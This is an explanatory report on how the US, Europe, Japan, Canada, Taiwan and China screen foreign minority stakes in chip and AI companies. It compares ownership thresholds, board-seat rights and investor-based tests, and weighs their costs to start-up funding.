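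In May 2025 Japan ended its exemptions for investors who are obliged by foreign law or a contract to help a foreign government gather information. These investors must now notify the government of stakes of 1% or more, whatever they promise. The rule does not name China, but China's National Intelligence Law is the obvious example of a foreign law that imposes this duty. The coalition that took power in October 2025 agreed to create a Japanese counterpart to CFIUS.

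### The new European regulation has no percentage

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), every EU country must screen foreign investments in certain sensitive businesses and require approval before the purchase. The list includes chip design, reusable semiconductor IP cores and chip design software. The regulation took legal effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, the weaker 2019 regulation remains in force, which lets countries choose whether to screen.

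The new regulation defines a foreign investment as one that creates lasting and direct links with a company and enables "effective participation in the management or control" of it. An investor without decisive influence can still meet this test if it can materially affect the company's policy, behaviour or decisions through shares, votes, contracts, leverage from supplier relationships or significant board representation. The regulation does not cover purely financial purchases by investors who do not intend to influence the company. Each country may add its own voting threshold.

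This test covers more kinds of influence than a percentage threshold would, but it does not cover access to information alone. A foreign fund that owns 8% of a French chip IP firm and has a silent observer on the firm's board may learn a lot without materially affecting any decision. The regulation's preamble justifies advance approval partly by the danger of "irreversible access to sensitive information", but an investor who gains only access may not need that approval. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) describes minority stakes as an open question, which European Commission guidelines are due to address. The Commission has also announced work on portfolio investments below the level of control, and on how the risks from several investments add up.

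The regulation already deals with part of that last problem. The Commission may send all member states an opinion about two or more investments that are risky only in combination, for example because one investor made them all. Unigroup's three offers in Taiwan would have fitted that description.

In practice, investors still go by national rules, which may change before 2028. Germany plans to merge its screening rules into a single Investment Screening Act. In an interview reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*, Ge Wenting, an adviser with the law firm Freshfields, warned Chinese companies that many countries already set very low thresholds and that board seats or vetoes can also trigger compulsory notice.

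### Canada, Taiwan and China

The Canadian government can review, on national security grounds, the purchase of any stake, however small, in a business with operations in Canada. In November 2022 it ordered three Chinese companies to sell their interests in lithium exploration firms, including minority shareholdings. If an investor taking a minority stake voluntarily notifies the government, the government has 45 days to begin a review. Otherwise it has five years.

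In March 2024 the Canadian parliament added a requirement for foreign investors to notify the government before acquiring certain minority stakes. It will take effect only once regulations name the sectors it covers. Investors in those sectors will have to notify if they gain a right such as nominating a director and could also obtain material non-public technical information or direct the use of important assets. Under the American rule, either technical access or a board seat is enough.

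Taiwan's strictest rules apply to mainland Chinese investors, and to companies registered elsewhere if mainland investors control them or hold more than 30% of them. Since December 2020, officials have applied the 30% test at each layer of ownership instead of multiplying percentages down the chain. If a mainland company owns 40% of a Hong Kong company, which owns 40% of a Singaporean fund, the fund now counts as mainland Chinese because both stakes are above 30%. Under the old method, the mainland stake in the fund would have been 16%, which is below the threshold.

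China also reviews foreign stakes in its own companies. A foreign investor must report a deal in advance if the deal would give it actual control of a business in important information technology or another key technology. Actual control includes holding half the shares or having any arrangement that lets the investor significantly influence decisions on business, personnel, finance or technology. As written, this definition leaves room for Chinese officials to treat a foreign investor with an 8% stake and a veto over research plans as controlling the company.

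### Four stakes in one company

The table shows whether a foreign investor must notify the government before buying a stake in a chip company, depending on whether the company is American, British, German or Japanese. In each case, the company is publicly traded and licenses processor blocks to makers of AI accelerators. Its designs are on all four governments' sensitive lists, and it would need an export licence to send them to the investor's country. The investor is a private company from outside the EU, and none of the four governments exempts it because of its nationality.

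| Stake | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, bought on the stock exchange, no other rights | No | No | No | No, if it accepts the exemption's conditions |
| 8% with a board observer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 15% in non-voting shares, held by the largest customer | No, unless the investment brings technical access or a role in decisions | No | No | Yes |
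| 24.9% with a board seat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The 3% stake is below the German and British thresholds, and it carries none of the rights that would bring it under CFIUS review. It exceeds Japan's 1% threshold, so the investor can avoid giving prior notice only if it accepts the exemption's conditions, and it must still report the purchase afterwards. A state-owned investor without accreditation would have to notify Japan in advance. State ownership would not change the mandatory requirements in Germany, Britain or the United States.

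The four countries differ most clearly on the 8% stake. In the United States, an observer's seat makes it a covered investment, and the export licence requirement makes filing compulsory. In Japan, attending board meetings rules out the exemption. In Britain and Germany, the seat counts only if the government learns of it and concludes that it gives the investor enough influence, which would be hard to argue for an observer who only listens.

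The customer's 15% stake carries no votes, so it doesn't count toward the German thresholds, which measure votes. Britain counts shares, but 15% is below its threshold. British ministers could still call in the purchase, since a customer that provides most of a company's revenue may have material influence over it. In the United States, the result depends on when a customer's access counts as part of its investment, which is unsettled. Japan requires notice because it counts shares as well as votes, and the stake exceeds the 10% limit for ordinary investors in core sectors.

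An investor buying 24.9% with a board seat must file in the United States because of the seat and in Germany because of its voting share. In Britain it doesn't have to notify the government, even though it would sit on the board and, at normal turnout, could block a change to the company's constitution. But ministers can call in a deal they weren't notified of for up to five years after completion, so an investor at this level would often be wise to notify voluntarily. Buying another 0.2 percentage points would make notification compulsory, though the investor's access and influence would hardly change.

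Only the 3% stake requires no mandatory notice in any of the four countries. The customer's stake requires notice only in Japan, as long as the customer's technical access comes only from the supply contract. G42 was to hold this type of stake in Cerebras after giving up its voting rights.

### Other American rules use other lines

A US company that wants clearance to handle classified defence work must complete a form disclosing any foreigner who owns 5% or more of any class of its shares. The form also covers foreign directors, debts and income, including any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of the company's revenue. Reporting such ties does not disqualify the company, but may lead the government to require safeguards.

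The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, draws the line at a 25% voting stake. Companies that take the money may not carry out joint research on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern", or license such technology to one. Under Commerce Department rules of September 2023, these entities include any company in which investors from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together hold at least 25% of the votes. The test applies to the subsidised company's partners, so a 20% Chinese shareholder in the subsidised company itself would not trigger it.

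One American export control is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Traditionally a listing covered only the named organisation, so a subsidiary with a different name could often keep buying. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own 50% or more of, individually or together. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the department modelled the rule on the Treasury's practice in financial sanctions. Under the rule, if one listed company held 30% of a chip distributor and another held 25%, the distributor would need the same licences as its owners.

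That rule is not in force as of December 2026. The department suspended it in November 2025, after about six weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension, which applies to every country, was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it until 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions apply only to listed entities and addresses, according to Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. The Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads are on the list, but their majority-owned subsidiaries are not automatically covered.

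The department's November 2026 rule on cloud computing sets no ownership percentage. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster, these are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean company with a Singaporean parent and a 40% Chinese shareholder would not meet that description.

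### American money going the other way

The United States also restricts what its own investors may buy in China. Since January 2025 they have had to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, and they are barred from making others. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. It is concerned less with the money than with the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment and help a company succeed. These rules address know-how passing from the investor to the company, the reverse of what CFIUS worries about, but the Treasury still has to decide when a small holding provides only money.

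The current regulations, published in November 2024, exempt shares traded on a stock exchange, whatever the percentage. They also exempt a limited partner who commits no more than $2 million to a fund, or who has a contractual promise that the fund will not use the partner's money for restricted deals. Investors lose these exemptions if they gain rights, such as a board seat, beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. An American who buys 6% of a listed Chinese chip designer on the exchange can therefore be exempt, while one who buys 1% of a private Chinese chip designer directly is not.

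In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed rules to implement the COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. The proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), keeps current definitions and concepts where they are consistent with the Act, so the idea of a harmless minority holding should largely carry over. The main changes concern which companies Americans may invest in. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would add biotechnology to the banned sectors and ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, a category the proposal calls "super intelligence" systems. The current ban covers only AI systems with certain uses or above certain amounts of training computation. Comments are due by 7 December 2026.

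### Where the numbers come from

Most of these percentages come from other fields of law, where they serve other purposes. In British company law, a holder of more than 25% can block major decisions. Britain's screening law uses the same bands as the public register of people with significant control over companies, which was created in 2016 to show who owns or controls them.

The 10% threshold comes from statistics. To make countries' figures comparable, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, define a cross-border holding of at least 10% of the votes as direct investment and anything less as portfolio investment. Governments that wanted to screen direct investment often adopted the 10% threshold along with the definition. The EU's new regulation keeps the statistical definition's idea of a lasting link between investor and company but drops the 10%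 threshold.

The 5% line for defence contractors matches the one at which American securities law requires shareholders to disclose their stakes. Congress set that threshold at 10% in 1968 and cut it to 5% in 1970, mainly to warn other shareholders of a possible takeover. Accountants presume that an investor with 20% of a company has significant influence over it, which may have made 20% a natural compromise for Germany. Japan's 1% matches its company law, which generally lets a holder of 1% of the votes put a proposal to the shareholders' meeting. The 50% in export controls is an ordinary majority, which the Treasury had already used for sanctions.

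All these numbers measure ownership or voting power, and none was originally an estimate of how much an investor learns. The rules that track access do so through conditions added to the number or used instead of it. Examples include Japan's promise not to seek technical information and the American test for covered investments. Canada's new requirement will be another once it takes effect, and Germany's provision on information rights partly serves this purpose. The form for American defence contractors would also identify a foreign customer that supplies most of a company's revenue, even if that customer owned no shares, which the other rules mostly miss.

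## Should review depend on the size of the stake, the rights attached or the investor?

A government that wants to review only some small stakes can select them by size, by the rights attached, or by who is buying. Most countries combine these tests, and the debate is mainly about which should matter most.

### Size

An investor can apply a percentage rule without a lawyer, and an official can check the stake against the share register without reading a contract. A fund that only wants a return can avoid review by staying below the threshold. A percentage rule is reasonable for listed companies, whose small shareholders usually see only the published accounts.

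A 10% notification threshold works badly for start-ups, where a 2% investor may have an observer at every board meeting. An investor who doesn't want to notify can also stop at 9.9%. A stake can even cross the threshold without the investor buying or selling shares. If an investor holds 12% of a start-up and the company issues 50% more shares to raise money, the stake falls to 8%, but the investor keeps the same observer and the same contract. Conversely, if a listed company buys back and cancels a tenth of its shares, a passive 9.5% holder who doesn't sell ends up with 10.6%.

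Lowering the ownership threshold for review brings in large numbers of harmless holders, so Japan's 1% rule needs exemptions for investors who make promises about board seats and technical information. Because those promises concern investors' rights, a very low threshold tends to become a rights test that requires more paperwork.

### Rights

Review should depend more on rights than on size, because rights are a better guide to what the investor can see and do. This is why CFIUS can review a 2% stake with an observer seat but not a 12% stake with no special access or say in decisions.

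The weakness of basing review on rights is that only the investor and the company know what they agreed, so officials may never hear of a deal that isn't filed. Honest parties can also sign a contract with no special rights and later start sharing information informally. A fund manager who has lunch with the chief engineer every month can hear how the chip is progressing without any contractual right to know.

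A rights test is also harder to apply, because someone has to interpret the contract. The venture capital industry made this complaint from the start. Kupor (2018), then chair of NVCA, told the Senate that venture firms raise money from diverse limited partners, including foreign ones who want the same returns as anyone else. When Treasury drafted its rules the following year, NVCA raised 11 issues and asked for clearer, more focused rules. Axios' *Venture capital industry wants more clarity on foreign investment rules* (2019) described the worry that the rules would make it needlessly difficult for venture firms to operate. The complaint still has some force, because it is unclear whether "necessary" technical information includes the reasons a design failed. A start-up that can't tell whether it must file will probably file or look for an American investor.

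### The investor

Tests based on stake size or rights treat a Canadian pension fund and a Chinese state fund alike if they buy the same shares on the same terms. An investor test distinguishes between them, and the current US administration wants to rely on it more. In the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump says restrictions will ease in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. He specifically welcomes allies' sovereign wealth funds and promises them a fast track. He says the government will use every available legal tool to restrict investors affiliated with China, but will still welcome passive investment from everyone. The policy therefore combines an investor test with a rights test and sets no percentage thresholds.

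The fast track is the Known Investor Program, which Treasury announced in May 2025 and then tried out with some of the committee's most frequent filers. Investors who join will give the committee detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) sets out the proposed conditions:

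- The investor has filed at least three deals in the past three years and expects to file another within 12 months.
- No adversary government, and no company on certain US restricted lists, holds more than 10% of the investor or can appoint one of its directors.
- No other company based in an adversary country, or citizen of one, holds more than 25%.
- None of its directors or officers lives in an adversary country or is a citizen of one.
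- It does not knowingly use equipment from companies on certain of those lists.

Officials also ask who holds more than 5% of the investor, who its limited partners and regular co-investors are, and which shareholders attend its meetings. The questionnaire also covers informal conduct that a contract leaves out, such as how the investor's board representatives share a company's information with colleagues and how often the investor has used a veto in the past five years.

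Two of the earlier cases show how the conditions would work. G42 could not have joined while it still ran Huawei equipment, because Huawei is on one of the lists. The fund that bought Imagination would also have failed the conditions if officials counted China Reform as part of the Chinese state, because China Reform's indirect interest of about 35% was well over the 10% limit.

But failing these conditions only excludes an investor from the fast-track programme. It creates no duty to file and triggers no review. Treasury says membership will not guarantee any outcome, and Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the legal deadlines for reviews are not expected to change. A US official said in September 2026 that the programme should start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

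Industry bodies support the idea but object to the details. CTA (2026), the trade association for consumer technology companies, warns that an investor with hundreds of subsidiaries might have to describe all of them, and that European investors will hesitate to hand over personal data on every director. It also objects that ordinary business in China could disqualify an ally's company. Pillsbury (2026) agrees that even very limited ties, including those that are legal under US law, will probably exclude investors. A Dutch fund with one Chinese citizen on its board would not qualify, whatever that director's role. A small foreign venture fund making its first American investment would not qualify either, because it has no record of filings. Chip start-ups may need such funds more than they need large investors that file every few months.

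CTA would also add France, Germany, Japan and South Korea to the list of excepted states, which now includes the original three and New Zealand. This would go much further than faster review, because the committee could no longer review a qualifying Japanese investor's non-controlling stake at all, even if the stake came with an observer seat at an AI chip designer. It would also free much staff time, since Japanese investors file often.

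### Who is behind the fund?

An investor test depends on how much the government knows about the investor, and people who want tougher screening focus on this problem. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), Swift and Soh (2026) argue that hidden ownership is a bigger problem than slow approvals. They point out that a voluntary programme collects information from investors with nothing to hide, while a hostile investor can set up an American company in minutes and stay hidden. Americans form more than two million companies a year, far too many for the committee to track.

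Swift and Soh offer three cases. The Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA, which insured CIA and FBI officials, and CFIUS looked into the deal only afterwards. Canyon Bridge bid for Lattice with Chinese state money. Shell companies bought a trailer park next to a stealth bomber base. These cases are good evidence that ownership can be hard to see, but none involves a minority stake, and in the Lattice case the parties filed and the President blocked the deal. Swift and Soh also overstate the law's weakness when they write that adversaries with American shell companies can bypass CFIUS entirely. A Delaware company that a foreigner controls is still foreign under the rules. The shell does make the investor harder to find, so a deal may go unreviewed because officials never hear of it.

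Swift and Soh's main remedy is to enforce the Corporate Transparency Act of 2020, which requires companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owns them. They say the Treasury's implementing rule exempts more than 99% of the companies Congress meant to cover. Full enforcement would help with cases like the ones they describe, but less with small stakes held through funds, because companies must report only people who own at least 25% of the company or have substantial control over it. A foreign state that supplied 15% of a venture fund's money and had no say in running it would probably not appear in those reports.

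In its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, wants CFIUS to cover venture investments by Chinese entities generally. It also wants CFIUS to keep a registry of Chinese-origin companies in the United States, including firms with Chinese financing. Chinese-origin companies in strategic industries would have to report minority stakes, and companies that take federal money would need approval before accepting any Chinese investment. ITIF would free up some of the attention this requires with a "white list" of approved nations. An essay in City Journal argues for the milder step of enforcing the existing disclosure rules on company ownership and venture investment.

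FDD and ITIF both want to know more about the investor, and neither asks for a lower ownership threshold. ITIF also wants to treat Chinese investors differently whatever their rights. The committee can already review a Chinese venture stake that comes with a board seat or technical access. ITIF's proposal would add stakes without such rights, which the White House promises to welcome.

Country lists also go out of date. Cleary Trade Watch notes that the administration's list still names the Venezuelan government of Nicolás Maduro, who lost power in January 2026. Swift and Soh say that third countries help adversaries get around US controls, and they would exclude investors from any country that the Commerce Department classes as a non-market economy. Adding more countries brings a government closer to reviewing every investor again.

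The table applies a simple version of each test to five stakes in a chip start-up. The size rule covers holdings of 10% or more, the rights rule follows the American definition, and the investor rule covers any stake linked to a rival state.

| Stake in the start-up | Size rule | Rights rule | Investor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and a board observer, held by a rival state's fund | No | Yes | Yes, if officials know who owns the fund |
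| 8% and no special rights, held by the same fund | No | No | Yes, if officials know who owns the fund |
| 12% and no special rights, held by an ally's pension fund | Yes | No | No |
| 8% and a board seat, held by an American-managed fund with a rival state as its main limited partner | No | Only if the fund counts as foreign | Yes, if officials trace the money |
| 5% and a board seat, held by an ally's company that also works with a rival state's chip firms | No | Yes | Depends on whether partners count |

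American-managed funds are the hardest case in practice. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, tells venture managers, including those who have never dealt with the committee, that the identity of their limited partners now matters to it. Paine and colleagues think it is reasonable to focus on general partners, because they normally get the technical information, but accept that this leaves a way around the rules.

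### What screening costs

The best evidence on how review affects start-up funding comes from the 2018 FIRRMA pilot programme. Paine and colleagues report that the number of start-ups getting funded in the affected industries fell by 10%, more than the loss of Chinese money alone would explain. Chinese investors had taken part in about 10% of funding rounds in those industries before the programme, so the 39% fall in start-ups backed by Chinese firms would by itself have cut the total by only about 4%.

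Much of the difference seems to come from American investors. Venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their American investments by about 29%, compared with their investments abroad. Start-ups that already had Chinese shareholders found it harder to raise their next round, perhaps because new investors wondered why existing ones weren't taking part. Newly funded start-ups also became less innovative on average. In biotechnology, companies with Chinese backers were more likely than before to suspend drug projects or license them to others.

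It isn't clear how well this carries over to AI chips. Chip start-ups spend even more money before their first sale, so losing an investor should hurt them more. But Cerebras quickly found other investors during the AI boom, an option that a weaker company in 2018 didn't have. Chinese investors also gave biotechnology firms a route into Chinese clinical trials, and AI chip designers have no close equivalent now that export controls cover their best products.

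European figures suggest a similar effect. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) compares cross-border deals across countries, industries and years as governments introduced screening between 2007 and 2022. The economists estimate that Europe would have had about 2,000 more deals in the screened sectors without screening, a reduction of roughly 22% to the 7,200 that took place. Governments blocked very few deals, and the economists attribute the loss mostly to uncertainty and legal costs. They mention a Viennese maker of children's electronic toothbrushes that went through screening when a Japanese company bought it.

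Some of the 2,000 lost deals involved investors the rules were meant to deter, but the study can't separate them from harmless investors who gave up. The drop was larger for investors from outside the OECD, as a government would hope if screening worked. It was also larger for purely financial investors, which is harder to defend because they have less use for the technology themselves.

Blocking a takeover can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Shielding or Stifling* (2025), which covers takeovers that CFIUS blocked between 2008 and 2017, found that small firms produced about 18% fewer patented inventions after news of the first blocked takeover in their sector. The effect lasted around three years. One likely reason is that founders and their backers often hope to sell to a larger company, and a blocked sale makes that look less likely. Minority stakes seldom offer founders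 that kind of exit, so blocking one should do less damage.

Delay is a smaller problem for most deals. Over the past five years the committee approved about 70% of deals in the first 30 or 45 days and more than 90% eventually, according to the Treasury Department. These rates exclude deals that the parties never attempted, and delay can still be a serious problem for a start-up that is about to run out of cash.

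Lighter review is particularly appealing for Gulf investment. Cerebras and Rain AI alone don't establish how much the sector depends on the Gulf, but they show why a government that wants more American chip designers might hesitate to turn these investors away. Cerebras depended on the Gulf far more for orders than for share capital, so a rule that discouraged Gulf shareholders would have left most of that dependence in place.

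### Guarding the technology instead

Some people would protect the technology directly rather than focus on shareholders. Most documented losses came through engineers, licences and hackers. A company is better protected against all three, and against a prying investor, if it limits which staff can open its design files, logs who does, and needs an export licence to send the files abroad. It then matters much less who owns 8% of the company.

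Existing law already restricts some access to technology regardless of the size of an investor's stake. Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, a "deemed export". Buchalter warns companies that sharing designs or software with foreign engineers, or training them, can raise this problem. If a board observer is a Chinese citizen and the slides contain controlled design details, the company may need a licence before the meeting, even if the observer's fund owns only 1%. Cerebras's export licences bind its customers in a similar way. CFIUS can impose conditions only on risks that other laws don't deal with, so Congress already treats investment review as a backstop to those laws.

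The administration's view of mitigation agreements strengthens this case. Trump's memorandum says the government will stop using complex, open-ended agreements for investments from adversary countries and will prefer actions that a company can finish by a set date. An observer seat can be given up by a set date, but an investor's engineers have to be kept away from the design files for as long as the investor holds its shares. If CFIUS can't require that lasting restriction, someone else has to.

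Export controls also do harm, but to different people. Paine and colleagues cite a study in which American chip suppliers lost profits, jobs and market value after export controls ended their sales to Chinese buyers. Meanwhile, other countries sold China similar goods in record quantities. An American rule from 2007 did reduce Chinese imports of products with military uses, but the affected Chinese firms became more likely to invest in research and to hold patents. ITIF wants the committee to cover joint ventures in China, but only if the EU, Japan and South Korea adopt similar rules, because otherwise American firms would lose the sales.

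People who favour investment review reply that these measures don't address a shareholder's influence. A company that delays a chip to please a shareholder has exported nothing, and no access log would record the decision. Export controls don't normally cover launch dates or customer lists, and a security standard wouldn't keep board papers from a director, who is entitled to them. Paine and colleagues also argue against leaving the matter to companies. A start-up that takes foreign money bears little of the harm if its technology ends up helping another country's military, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing that. A mandatory standard could correct this, but it would be expensive for a 30-person start-up, perhaps more so than an occasional filing.

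The reply is right about influence, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Investment review deals with the votes, board seats and vetoes that an investor gets by contract. It does much less about a customer whose orders the company needs to survive, as at Cerebras.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better information would narrow some of these disputes. Nobody outside government knows how often an observer or a limited partner passes on what they learn. It is also unclear how many of the 2,000 missing European deals involved investors any government would have wanted to keep out, or whether American investors would now replace the foreign backers a chip start-up had lost. FDD assumes that disclosure rules would expose hostile owners, but a state that hides behind shell companies might also lie in its disclosures. Officials could test FDD's assumption by checking a sample of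 past disclosures against intelligence reports. Treasury could also publish how many of its reviews concern minority stakes and how many of those end in conditions, which would settle much of the argument about whether the committee wastes its time.

People who agree on the effects of a strict rule could still disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose that 200 chip and AI start-ups would get funding each year without the rule, that the rule would stop 10% of them from getting it, and that it would prevent one serious leak every two years. For each leak prevented, 40 start-ups would go unfunded, most of which would probably have failed anyway. One person might support the rule because the leak could have exposed a flaw in a widely licensed processor core, while another might oppose it because one of the 40 start-ups might have become the next Nvidia.

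They could also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Under the Known Investor Program, investors have to prove their distance from China before they get easier treatment. CTA wants Treasury to look for actual risk before it counts a factory in China against a French or Japanese company. When a Chinese investment carries no rights, the White House is willing to rely on the terms of the deal, but ITIF isn't. Better evidence on whether passive investors stay passive would narrow that disagreement, though ITIF would probably still oppose letting a strategic rival hold shares.
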